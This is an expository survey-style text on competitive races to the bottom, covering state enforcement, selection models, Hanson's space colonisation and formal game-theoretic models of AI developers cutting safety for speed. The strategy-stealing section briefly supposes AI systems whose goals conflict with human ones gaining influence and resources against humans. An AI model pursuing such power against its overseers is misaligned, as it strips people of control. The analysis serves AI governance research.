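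Even when governments respond to each other, they need not end up at the lowest standard. *The Race to the Middle* (2025) points out that companies like familiar rules, that rules are more useful when they fit with those of other states, and that a state with unusual rules is more likely to provoke federal intervention. The advantages of having rules similar to other states' can outweigh what a state would gain from having the laxest ones.

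A newer study is less reassuring. If states are racing to the bottom, a state should relax enforcement when its competitors are laxer but feel no pressure to tighten it when they are stricter. Konisky and Woods found this pattern in 35 years of state enforcement of federal rules on surface mining and air pollution. For mining, it was stronger under Republican presidents. The pattern supports the theory that competition pushes enforcement down, but it doesn't show that enforcement fell anywhere near zero.

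The two findings may be consistent, because enforcement is harder to see than law. Repealing a popular pollution law will make the news, but a state can offer firms much the same relief by sending out fewer inspectors, and few voters will notice.

### Finding out what a cut would gain

The most direct evidence comes from competitors that keep more of the good than their rivals. In New York, a driver whose car failed its test was 11% less likely to return to the same garage the following year. Owners of luxury cars were less inclined to change garages, and competition had no significant effect on their cars' pass rates. Competition does not threaten care if careful firms keep or gain customers.

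When firms can hide what they give up, analysts should compare their behavior when they are watched and when they are not. Volkswagen fitted cars with devices that detected laboratory tests and lowered emissions during them, so only road measurements showed how much the cars polluted in use. Researchers later used road data to study other carmakers too, and found more cheating where competition was fiercer, according to Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat*. An analyst who had only the laboratory results would have concluded that competition was not increasing pollution.

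It also helps to work out who bears the loss and when. Managers may care a great deal about their firm's reputation and still cut its safety checks if the failures will come to light only after they have left. In the five-firm example, a manager who expects to still be at the firm for only half of the harm counts 2 units instead of 4. If the courts make the firm bear 32% of the harm, its share is 6.4 units, but the manager counts only 3.2 and still cuts the checks.

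## Do those who hold back disappear over time?

A rival that holds back and loses can usually try again. A runner who trains less than the others finishes behind them but can enter again next year. Alexander's artistic rats could not try again, because holding back shrank their share of each generation until none were left.

This second process is selection. It happens only if the results of one round change how many competitors of each kind enter the next, and if successors resemble those they came from.

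Selection can favour those who hold back. In the raffle for a prize of 100, suppose two rivals start with 100 units each, and one spends 90 while the other spends 25. The bigger spender wins 78% of the time, but counting the units each has kept, it ends with 88 on average and the other with 97. If both kinds grow by reinvesting everything they end with, the bigger spenders die out. If the kept units are free evenings, which nobody can reinvest, only the prizes add to growth and the bigger spenders take over. A good is therefore most likely to be lost to selection when keeping it does nothing for growth.

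### A small disadvantage over a long time

Suppose two groups start out equal and one grows 0.1% a year faster. The ratio between them is multiplied by 1.001 every year, so after t years the slower group's share of the total is

1 / (1 + 1.001ᵗ).

That is about 27% after 1,000 years and about 1% after 4,600. The table shows other gaps in growth.

| Gap in yearly growth | Slower group's share after 1,000 years | Years until its share is 1% |
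|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 47.5% | 46,000 |
| 0.1% | 27% | 4,600 |
| 1% | 0.005% | 460 |
| 10% | practically none | 48 |

Under the formula, any constant disadvantage eventually drives the slower group's share toward zero, but a temporary one does not. If the gap of 0.1% closes after 1,000 years, the slower group keeps its 27% share from then on. If the gap instead halves every 500 years, the group's share never falls below about 33%.

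A group can keep growing while its share of the population falls. If two groups start at the same size and one grows 0.1% a year while the other grows 0.2%, the slower group's share falls from half to 27% after 1,000 years, but the group has grown to 2.7 times its original size. On an island with room for only 1,000 rats, the same difference in growth rates would cut the slower group from 500 to about 270. Selection wipes out the slower group only when space or resources are limited, or when the larger group can take what the smaller one has.

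People can also take up a way of life without inheriting it. If one in every 10,000 members of the faster group switches to the slower group each year, and nobody switches back, the slower group settles at 10% of the population instead of vanishing. The 10% is the yearly conversion rate, 0.01%, divided by the gap in yearly growth, 0.1%. Alexander's rats lose all their art partly because he assumes that new artistic sects rarely appear. Conversion from the slower group to the faster one speeds up the slower group's decline.

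### A frontier that burns what it reaches

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson applied selection to the settlement of space. He imagined colonists who send out "seeds", spacecraft that settle around a star, grow, and launch more seeds. Whoever lands first keeps the star, and nobody can enforce a claim to a star that no one has reached. He assumed that colonists differ in their values, each colony makes its own choices, and the process continues for a very long time.

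Suppose a colony launches 1,000 seeds and one in 100 survives, which gives it ten successors. Another colony sends its seeds faster, so that only one in 1,000 survives and it has a single successor. The second colony's line no longer multiplies, but it gets to the next stars sooner. As long as colonies at the front are still multiplying, some of their descendants can give up a little of that growth for speed and pull ahead. This stops only when no growth is left to give up. The front then moves at

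the largest possible x / T for which N / A is at least 1,

where x is how far a seed flies, T is the time from one landing to the next, N is the number of seeds a colony launches, and A is the number it must launch for one to survive.

Hanson concluded that colonists at the front would come to value mainly whatever kept them there. Those who fell behind would share these values and hurry to catch up, instead of building a lasting civilization. He compared the process to a wildfire that consumes the kindling but leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched.

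So even in this model, the colonists leave behind resources that can't support fast growth. Hanson suggested that this could explain why astronomers see so many apparently unused stars. Slower colonists with different values might live on what the first wave left. If they set out from the same place at about the same time and moved at 79% of the first wave's speed, they would reach about half the volume it reached. Hanson wrote that neglecting such slower waves was perhaps the most serious gap in the paper.

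In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a future in which minds can copy themselves and those that do nothing but work multiply fastest, so that play, humour and love gradually vanish. In a darker version, people hand over one mental task after another to specialized programs until no conscious mind remains. Hobbies might survive as a way to show off ability, but Bostrom doubted that this would last, because future minds might find more efficient ways to prove their abilities.

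Both arguments depend on the disadvantage persisting. Bostrom's also depends on minds being able to do useful work without the valued trait, which nobody has shown for consciousness. If any mind that can plan and examine itself is conscious, selection for capable minds will preserve consciousness, though not necessarily happiness.

### Compete now, enjoy later

One reply is that people with good values can copy the winning strategy and enjoy the gains afterwards. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano applied this to AI systems whose goals conflict with human ones. Suppose such systems control 1% of the world's resources and humans control 99%. If humans split into 99 groups, each with 1%, and each group gains influence as effectively as the AI systems do, then by symmetry each can expect to end up with as much as the AI systems, and humans would keep 99% overall. Christiano credits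 the argument to Jessica Taylor and notes that it assumes that for every strategy the AI systems could use, a group of humans of similar size has an equivalent one.

In space, according to this reply, settlers who value happiness should race as fast as anyone and start to enjoy the stars only once nobody can overtake them. Their ships would carry little extra, since instructions for what to do later take up almost no room. If the instructions slowed a ship by one part in a trillion, it would be only a hundredth of a light year behind after ten billion light years.

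The race has an end, because the expansion of space is carrying distant galaxies out of reach. If it went on forever, even that delay would eventually decide who got nearly everything. Settlers can also protect stored instructions from copying errors far better than animals protect their genes, so they can more easily keep to the original plan.

The outcome also depends on the number of generations. *Space races* points out that Hanson's colonists make short hops, so selection acts over many generations, whereas long flights would allow only a few. With a disadvantage of 1% per generation, a group that starts at half the total still has 47.5% after ten generations, but only about 0.005% after 1,000.

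Waiting until the race ends works only for goods that can be enjoyed later, such as concert halls. Parents can't postpone a child's childhood, and later happiness doesn't undo suffering that the race has already caused. The settlers must also stop racing when the time comes, which takes foresight and self-control over an enormous span of time.

Copying can also fail in other ways. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* uses the example of an investment fund that holds 90% of all wealth. By Taylor's reasoning, the fund should be able to keep at least 90% forever by copying its competitors. But competitors hide what they do, so the fund may not know what to copy. Even if it does know, it may not be able to carry out the strategy. Similarly, humans might not understand an AI system's strategy, or might understand it but be unable to use it.

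Some goals are also easier to pursue than others. A machine that increases sales is simpler to build than one that increases wisdom, because sales are easier to measure. People who refuse to lie or torture can't copy a strategy that depends on either. Those who need air, food and medicine have more to defend than those who don't.

Threats cause a further problem, because Taylor's argument is about dividing a fixed total. Suppose a group with 1% of the resources credibly threatens to destroy everything unless it gets 10%. The others would be better off keeping 90% than losing everything, so holding 99% of the resources doesn't protect them.

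These failures differ in how long they last. A secret usually comes out, and the gap then closes, but a refusal to use cruelty lasts as long as the principle behind it. If cruelty does bring faster growth, the refusal is the constant disadvantage that the arithmetic shows to be dangerous. There is little historical evidence on how often cruelty brings faster growth.

### Rivals who want the fight itself

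The two sides in an arms race would both prefer smaller armies, so a treaty could make both better off. The same is true of two space-faring groups that burn whole galaxies to travel 1% faster, if each wants the galaxies for something. Even a group that only wants to make paper clips would rather have the metal than the extra speed.

Some writers on the far future worry about rivals they call locusts, which want only to grow and consume as fast as possible and so would gain nothing from a treaty to slow down. This is a conflict of aims rather than a race to the bottom as the opening section defined it, because the locusts aren't giving up anything they value. The others would therefore have to stop locusts from arising or be able to defend themselves.

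How much the others would lose depends on whether attack or defence is easier in space. Distance favours the defender, because a group that reaches a star first may hold it with a small part of its resources. But the most productive structures might be too large to dodge an attack, and defence would then take a lot of resources. If defence takes few resources, locusts that grow slightly faster take more of the unclaimed stars, but they can't take the ones that others already hold.

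It also isn't clear that any settlers would turn into locusts. The worry is that rivals who first want power for some purpose gradually come to want it for its own sake, because rivals who want only power waste less on other things. This requires values to drift, which settlers might prevent if they can store their aims reliably.

### How tight is real competition?

The blogger thezvi accepts the logic but argues that its conditions rarely hold. *Perfect Competition*, a follow-up to the essay on poisoned coffee, begins with the textbook case in which sellers have no freedom. That case requires many buyers and sellers, identical products, complete information, free transport, and no barriers to entering or leaving the market. If any of these is missing, sellers may be able to charge more than their costs and spend some of the difference on other things. Economics courses often cite farmers'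 markets as near-perfect competition, but thezvi considers them highly imperfect.

Some markets are harsher than the textbook case. Ride-hailing companies spent heavily to enter the market because each hoped to earn large profits after its rivals gave up. When too many firms make the same bet, none can break even, and those that have already spent the money find it hard to leave. thezvi counts airlines, at some points in their history, as another example.

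Imperfect competition doesn't by itself protect those who hold back, since even a disadvantage of 0.1% a year will eventually eliminate them if it lasts. thezvi's stronger argument is that conditions change. A society that leaves itself no reserves stops maintaining its roads and raising its children properly, and then collapses when something goes wrong. Companies rise and fall in a similar way.

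Suppose a lean group grows 0.1% a year faster than a careful one, but a famine kills half of the lean group and only a tenth of the careful one. If famines come every 500 years, the lean group's size relative to the careful group rises by 65% between famines and drops by 44% in each one. That is a net loss of about 8% per cycle, so the lean group eventually disappears. The lean group outgrows the careful one only if famines come more than about 590 years apart.

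This answer depends on the shocks continuing. thezvi concedes that a very advanced and increasingly static civilization might have few shocks left, which would make the danger much greater. The earlier essay also concedes that reassurance from everyday life doesn't apply to artificial general intelligence or any other very powerful optimizer. So the argument is strong against the claim that today's markets are about to consume everything, but it doesn't settle what will happen in the far future.

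### When selection favours cooperation

A more ambitious reply is that competition created many of the values people fear it will destroy. Humans and other animals evolved under fierce competition, yet they form friendships, play, and get angry at cheats. A group whose members help each other can beat one whose members don't, so selection can favour kindness.

The prisoner's dilemma in the opening section shows how. Each rival got 130 if both held back and 110 if both spent. If only one spent, the spender got 134 and the other got 106. Now suppose that the same pair meets five times on average, with a constant chance of stopping after each meeting. "Spenders" spend every time, while "reciprocators" hold back until their opponent spends, and spend from then on. Each kind grows in proportion to what it earns.

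| | Against a reciprocator | Against a spender |
|---|---|---|
| **Reciprocator earns** | 650 | 546 |
| **Spender earns** | 574 | 550 |

If pairs form at random and reciprocators make up more than 5% of the population, they earn more than spenders and their share grows. If each pair met only once, spenders would always earn more. This restraint needs no government, but rivals must meet repeatedly and be able to tell what the other did last time.

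Competition can also preserve variety. Plankton compete intensely in water that looks fairly uniform, yet no single kind has taken over. One reason is that a type often loses its advantage as it becomes common, because others adapt to exploit it. If the faster group's advantage falls to zero once it makes up 80% of the total, the slower group stays at 20% indefinitely.

Variety isn't the same as value, though, and many kinds of plankton wouldn't make up for the loss of music. Cooperation is limited too. Reciprocators hold back because an opponent can retaliate, so reciprocity doesn't protect animals, the very poor, or anyone else who can't. Large gaps in power would also weaken it among AI systems, since a system that could defeat all the others together wouldn't need their goodwill. And minds that could calculate exactly when cheating would benefit them might never develop the general rules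 against it that humans rely on.

AI systems might remember every past dealing and inspect each other's programs, which would make cheating harder than it is among people. They could then cooperate more than humans ever have, though not necessarily for anything humans care about.

### Do states select for the welfare of citizens?

States have conquered and copied each other for centuries, so their history should show what selection does. Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional selection in international relations*, argued that sovereign territorial states had competitive advantages over other forms of organization. For instance, they standardized weights and measures, and their more rational economies came with a greater capacity to wage war.

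Morgan MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in *Anarchy as Architect* (2024) that competitive pressure shapes how states are organized internally, and that technology affects which forms of organization succeed. When a state's power depends on healthy, educated and willing citizens, competition gives rulers a reason to treat them well. A technology that made citizens less necessary would weaken that reason.

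The earlier example of a firm that divides its effort between speed and care also applies to such a state, which divides its resources between arms and its citizens' welfare. If strength is arms³ × welfare, the strongest state spends 25 of its 100 units on welfare. If machines take over most work and fighting, so that strength becomes arms³ × welfare⁰·¹, the strongest state spends only about 3. This change in technology would put pressure on kind rulers as well as cruel ones to cut the other 22.

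The strength of the pressure depends on whether states behave like a population under natural selection. There are only about 200 of them, few disappear in any century, and a state's character can change completely with its government. With so few states, luck can easily outweigh a small advantage, and states don't pass on their institutions as faithfully as animals pass on their genes.

Restraint may disappear more because countries copy their rivals than because rivals destroy the countries that hold back. *Technological Change and the International System* examined two centuries of evidence and found that countries adopt new technologies faster when the international system is less concentrated. Its explanation is that leaders facing more competition fear attack or coercion and act to avoid it. Such imitation can spread a harmful practice faster than conquest would, but governments can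 also drop what they copied when the danger passes.

External pressure may also get too much of the blame. According to *War, Interaction Capacity, and the Structures of State Systems*, competition speeds up centralization only where states already have reasons to rule directly. Rivals at home also push leaders to maximize their resources, whatever the level of competition abroad. If so, removing the foreign threat wouldn't necessarily make a government demand less of its citizens.

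### Can anyone enforce a limit?

A tax can stop selection without banning growth. If one group grows 0.1% a year faster than another, a yearly tax of about 0.1% on the faster group's holdings removes its advantage. But somebody has to collect the tax, and no group can be free to leave and grow elsewhere. Bostrom therefore thought that controlling human evolution might require a "singleton", a single decision-making power at the highest level, which could be a world government or something looser.

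In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) argued that the character of future colonists depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. So far, living things have coordinated only locally, within a body or a tribe, and have competed on any larger scale.

Timing matters because enforcement gets harder once expansion is under way. In a 1998 exchange with Wei Dai about property rights in space, Hanson explained that any effective limit would slow the colonists who obeyed it. Those who broke it could get ahead, and the resources needed to catch them would grow roughly exponentially with their lead. If those resources doubled with each year of lead, catching a rule-breaker with a ten-year lead would take about 1,000 times as much as stopping the launch. Dai suggested that the enforcers would have to be other colonists in the same area.

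A power strong enough to stop every rival could also become a tyranny, or stop useful change along with harmful change. How much of that risk is worth taking depends on the speed of selection. With a gap of 0.1% a year, the slower group's share falls only from 50% to 47.5% in a century, so there is time to learn more before setting up anything permanent. With a gap of 10% a year, that share falls to 1% within 50 years.

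### Measuring selection in a real case

An analyst can estimate the gap in growth between the two groups from their market shares. Suppose careful firms fall from 50% of a market to 40% in ten years. The ratio of their share to the others' share drops from 1 to 0.67, which means they grew about 4% a year more slowly. If that gap stays constant, their share will be about 31% after another ten years. If their share is 37% instead, the gap has shrunk by about two thirds, and extending the first decade's trend would badly exaggerate the danger that careful firms will disappear.

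It also matters what happened to the careful firms that are missing. If they closed, the market is selecting against care, and the staff who knew how to provide it may have left the trade. If they are still in business but have lowered their standards to match their rivals, a rule that binds every firm could bring the standards back quickly.

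## Models of AI developers who trade safety for speed

In models of AI development, competitors sacrifice safety for speed, which can harm all of them, including the winner. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that most later work starts from. In this model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each can go faster by taking fewer precautions, but an AI built with too few may cause a disaster.

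Every team has a capability, c, which stands for talent, money and anything else that speeds up its work. Capabilities are random numbers between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works safely.

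For example, a team with a capability of 1.2 and a safety level of 0.9 scores 0.3. It loses to a team with a capability of 1.0 and a safety level of 0.5, which scores 0.5. The less capable team builds the AI, and the chance of a disaster is 50%.

Each team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds a rival's safe victory. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins safely, while one with an enmity of 1 finds a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. Enmity is therefore the effective prize, since it is how much more a safe winner gets than a loser.

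### How much safety a lead buys

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, one leads by 0.2, and enmity is 0.8. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the other team can win with any safety level below 0.3. Winning that way is worth almost 0.3 to the other team, while losing is worth only (1 − 0.8) × 0.5 = 0.1, so it overtakes. To stay ahead, the leader has to lower its own safety level until the other team would gain nothing by overtaking.

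To overtake a leader with safety s and a lead of Δ, the laggard must go down to just below s − Δ. That is also what winning would then be worth to it. Losing is worth (1 − e)s. The laggard stays behind if

s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which means s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or 1 if its lead is larger than e.

| Lead | Leader's safety when enmity is 0.8 | Leader's safety when enmity is 0.4 |
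|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1 |

With a lead of 0.2, lowering enmity from 0.8 to 0.4 cuts the chance of a disaster from 75% to 50%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging their projects.

The most alarming case is the first row, where the two teams are exactly level. Either team can then raise its chance of winning from even to certain with even the slightest cut in safety. Each undercuts the other until no precautions remain and a disaster is certain, however small the enmity. With an enmity of 0.4, each team gets nothing, when it could have expected 0.8 if both had chosen complete safety.

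This is total consumption. The all-pay auction described earlier did not produce it when the prize was modest, because a rival could stay out and keep its 100 units. In this model, a losing team gains nothing from its precautions, since only the winner's precautions affect the outcome.

### Three states of knowledge

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know less. If no team knows any capability, including its own, all choose the same safety level. A team that cuts its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.01/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth e × s. But one time in n, where n is the number of teams, it would have won anyway, and the cut then adds 0.01 to the chance of a disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

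s = µ / (e × n), up to a limit of 1.

If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses

s = c / (1 + e(n − 1)), again up to a limit of 1.

Weak teams then take the greatest risks. A strong team will probably win even without rushing, so it gains less from haste and would lose more in a disaster.

Their formulas give these chances of a disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
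|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 3 | 0% | 8% | 16% |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 40% | 50% | 54% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 3 | 0% | 17% | 33% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams don't know where they stand, because they can't tell whether cutting safety would win the race or only endanger a victory they would have had anyway. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI research in 2013 was close to this case, because organizations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

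Public knowledge of teams' capabilities can be safer or more dangerous than private knowledge. When each team knows only its own capability, the winner takes risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if all its rivals are weaker. When capabilities are public, the winner takes risks if the second team is close behind, which can happen whether the two are strong or weak. As µ rises, the chance that every team is weak falls much faster than the chance that the top two are close, so public knowledge is more dangerous when µ is high.

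The value of µ also determines how much the race depends on skill. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, while differences in capability can be as large as µ. When µ is 3, a team that is well behind can't catch up by taking risks, so the chance of a disaster is lower. When µ is close to 0, risk-taking decides who wins, and the only equilibrium is for every team to drop all its precautions. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest steering research towards kinds of AI where skipping precautions saves little time.

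More teams usually make a disaster more likely, except when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. When µ, which measures how much capability matters, is 5 and enmity is 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

### What luck changes

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps that model's scores, safety levels and enmity but lets a team with a lower score sometimes win. It uses Hirshleifer's rule based on the gap between rivals, with decisiveness written as m instead of k. At m = 6, a team whose score is 0.2 higher wins 77% of the time. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the 2013 one.

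In one model of AI races, more decisive races are usually more dangerous, and public knowledge of developers' capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive.

The apparent contradiction between the second result and the 2013 paper comes mainly from luck, which changes what happens in a close race. If two teams are evenly matched and know it, cutting safety by 0.01 raises a team's chance of winning by 0.01 × m/4. Winning is worth e × s more than losing, where e is enmity and s is the safety level. The cut also lowers the team's payoff by 0.01 in the half of races it would have won anyway, an average loss of 0.005. The gain and the loss balance at s = 2/(m × e). With an enmity of 0.9 and m at 6, both teams choose a safety level of 0.37, whereas without luck they would choose 0.

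The table compares the chance that the winner's AI is safe with and without luck, again with an enmity of 0.9.

| Known lead in capability | Without luck | With luck (m = 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 56% | 54% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 83% |

Luck makes close races much safer. It makes lopsided races somewhat more dangerous, because a reckless team that is behind sometimes wins. Public knowledge is dangerous because of close races, so luck removes much of the case against it. Emery-Xu and colleagues give an example with two states, an enmity of 0.9 and µ at 1.44, in which public knowledge is safer when m is below 6 and private knowledge is safer above that. By the 2013 formulas, the risks under public and private knowledge in this example are almost equal, at about 49.5%, when m is extremely large. A higher µ would make the difference much bigger, as the table of three states of knowledge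 shows.

So whether AI developers should reveal how advanced they are depends on how far apart they are and how reliably a small lead wins. In both models, teams are at least as safe when they don't know their own capability as when each team alone knows its own, though it is hard to make a developer forget what it has learned.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the dangers of private knowledge with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet Union exaggerated its missile programme, perhaps hoping that the United States would give up. American planners believed they were far behind and built faster. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, and by 1965 the American total was over 1,000. The case fits the model's prediction that a state will take risks if it thinks it is weak but is unsure of its rival's strength. It is only an illustration, because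 the researchers picked it to show how the model works. The speed of a missile programme is also a rough measure of the risks its builders took.

Another version of the model drops the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster, since a losing team may run dangerous tests before the race ends. Suppose two teams don't know their capabilities, µ and enmity are both 1, and the team with the highest score always wins. If only the winner's precautions count, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5. If both teams' precautions count equally, each chooses 0.25, because half of the protection it provides may go to its rival's AI.

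In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of competing states, the laggard has more reason for restraint. If it is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, it doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

### Does a fragmented industry take more risks?

In the 2013 model, extra teams are dangerous mainly because they make a close second more likely. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) found another reason. In its model, firms compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work, and each divides limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total is spread over more firms, the industry spends more of it on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

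Suppose the firms in an industry share 120 units of resources equally. Each unit a firm spends on speed is a ticket in a raffle that decides who wins the race. The chance that the winner's AI is safe equals the share of its resources it spent on safety. A firm gains only if it wins and its AI is safe.

| Firms | Units each firm has | Share spent on speed | Industry's total spending on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
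| 2 | 60 | 33% | 40 |
| 5 | 24 | 44% | 53 |
| 10 | 12 | 47% | 57 |

As in the earlier raffles, when a firm has more rivals, each new ticket it buys does less to lower the odds of the tickets it already holds, so it spends a larger share on speed. In this simplified version, the chance of a disaster equals that share, and it rises from 33% with two firms to 47% with ten.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that above a critical number of firms, the firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to make them worse off. For example, suppose a safe AGI is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the other firms, every firm loses 60 in a disaster, and all firms are equally likely to win. If the chance of a disaster is 40%, each of two firms expects to gain 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 60 = 6. With five firms, each expects 0.6 × 20 − 24, a loss of 12. But a firm that drops out while the others continue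 at the same risk expects to lose 24, so it stays in, although all five would do better if nobody built AGI.

This could explain why the heads of AI companies warn of catastrophe and ask for regulation while investing billions in development. They may want a rule that slows their competitors as well as themselves. But a company that hopes regulation will burden its rivals more than itself would behave the same way, so this behaviour is weak evidence that the industry has passed the critical number.

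In this model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the researchers work, explains that extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because each can devote more to it. A limit on computing power could therefore make a small industry more dangerous. The researchers also find that a firm can slow its rivals by convincingly committing to caution, and that a cautious public project can help.

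*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier paper by one of the three, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of rivals. Two rivals can be the worst case, and adding more makes everyone less reckless. All the players in this model deploy their technology, and the least restrained one determines the risk for everybody. The chance of winning follows Tullock's rule, so a less restrained technology is more likely to win.

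In equilibrium, all players choose the same level of looseness, which depends only on the player who most wants to win. If that player values victory as highly as it fears a catastrophe, and r is 1, the players can stop loosening only where loosening by a further 1% would cut the chance of survival by at least 0.17% with two players, or 0.08% with ten. With more players, each is less likely to win by loosening a little more, but has just as much to lose from a catastrophe.

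The two models differ in how competition creates danger. In one, extra firms divide a fixed pool of money and computing power, which can leave too little for safety. In the other, an extra firm brings its own resources, and everyone faces the risk created by the most reckless firm. The newcomer may then make each firm's chance of winning too small to justify much risk. A merger could therefore improve safety in one industry but do little for it, or even reduce it, in another. Neither model has been tested on real AI companies.

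Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that the advantage of being first can lead firms to deploy AI too early, especially when their systems are so alike that they tend to fail together. But a firm may instead let a rival take the risk and wait to learn from the result, and then too few firms enter.

### When carelessness spreads by imitation

Developers may copy whatever seems to work instead of calculating an equilibrium. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a population of teams that race in pairs and tend to imitate more successful teams. Careful teams take precautions, which reduce their payoff, and move at normal speed. Careless teams skip the precautions and move v times as fast, but with probability p they suffer a setback and lose everything they earned.

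In a short race, the final prize matters far more than any earnings along the way. Suppose v is 1.5, p is 60%, and the prize is worth 100 times the number of rounds a careful team needs to reach it. The table shows what a team earns per round.

| | Against a careful team | Against a careless team |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful team** | 50 | 0 |
| **Careless team** | 60 | 30 |

Each team earns 50 if everyone is careful and 30 if everyone is careless. But in a population that is half careful and half careless, careful teams average 25 and careless ones 45, so carelessness spreads by imitation. In general, being careful is better for the group when p is above 1 − 1/v, but it tends to spread by imitation only when p is above 1 − 1/(3v). With v at 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, carelessness spreads even though it makes the teams worse off.

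When the risk is above 78%, it is high enough to make teams careful without a rule. Below 33%, carelessness spreads, but it also earns the teams more. Adding teams widens the harmful range between these thresholds, because one careless team is enough to beat all the careful ones. But participants in the race experiment described earlier, which used the same difference in speed, were no more careful above the upper threshold than below it.

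In a long race, the prize is so distant that which teams others copy depends on the earnings in each round. Han and colleagues use a market worth 4 per round and precautions that cost 1. If nobody detects carelessness, it spreads when the risk, p, is below about 64%, although it earns the group more only when p is below 50%. If careless teams get caught half the time and earn nothing in those rounds, careful conduct spreads at every level of risk, even though the group would earn more by being careless when p is below 33%.

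Han and colleagues conclude that regulators of a long race may sometimes need to encourage risk-taking. That conclusion depends on measuring welfare only by what the developers earn. They checked that their short-race results hold when a setback also harms the other teams, but a disaster that kills or impoverishes people outside the industry would justify caution at a much lower p.

The pattern of competition also affects how many teams neglect safety. In simulations for *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues found that carelessness became much less common when a few teams had many more competitors than the rest. Arranging teams on a grid, where each had the same number of competitors, made little difference. They suggest that regulators might influence all the teams by concentrating on those with the most competitors.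 However, the simulations had at least 100 teams, so the result may apply better to the many companies that build AI products than to the handful at the frontier.

### Sharing the winnings

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds the windfall clause mentioned earlier to the 2013 model, so the winner gives a share t of its winnings to good causes. Every team values these donations, though less than keeping the money. The parameter d measures how bad a team finds it for the winnings to go to those causes, on the same scale as enmity, where 0 is as good as winning and 1 is as bad as a disaster.

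With less to fight over, teams behave as though enmity were

e × (1 − t) / (1 − t × d),

and the leader's safety is its lead divided by this smaller number. The table returns to the team with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, and sets d at 0.4.

| Share pledged | Effective enmity | Leader's safety | Leader's expected payoff | Laggard's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
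| 50% | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 83% | 0.2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

A pledge of 83% removes the risk of a disaster and makes both teams much better off. The leader keeps only a sixth of the money, but without the clause it had a 75% chance of getting nothing. A larger pledge costs the leader money without making the AI safer. The leader gains from a suitable clause if d is at most 0.8.

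Bova and colleagues find that teams have more reason to join the clause when the race is more dangerous. They also find that teams that join before they know their capabilities usually still prefer to have the clause after they find out. The exception is a leader already far enough ahead to be completely safe, which can only lose by giving money away.

The clause has less effect when two teams are exactly level. The 2013 formula then gives a safety level of 0 at any enmity above 0, so only a pledge of the entire windfall would help. If luck also affects who wins, a partial pledge helps too. At m = 6, halving the effective enmity of two level teams from 0.9 to 0.45 raises their safety from 0.37 to 0.74.

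A bigger difficulty is making the winner pay. By the time the money arrives, the race is over and the clause can no longer make it safer, so the winner would gain by keeping everything. The winner may also have become powerful enough to disrupt any legal proceedings. If rivals doubt that the winner will pay, they will cut their precautions as they would without the clause. A promise to share profits also does little if teams are racing for power or fame, which a winner can't easily share.

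### What the models take for granted

In the 2013 model and the later versions of it covered here, each team chooses its level of safety once. Real developers can change course after an accident or when a rival slows down. Han and colleagues include teams that copy their opponent's last move, but they don't let a developer stop and wait. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) does allow this (see the next section).

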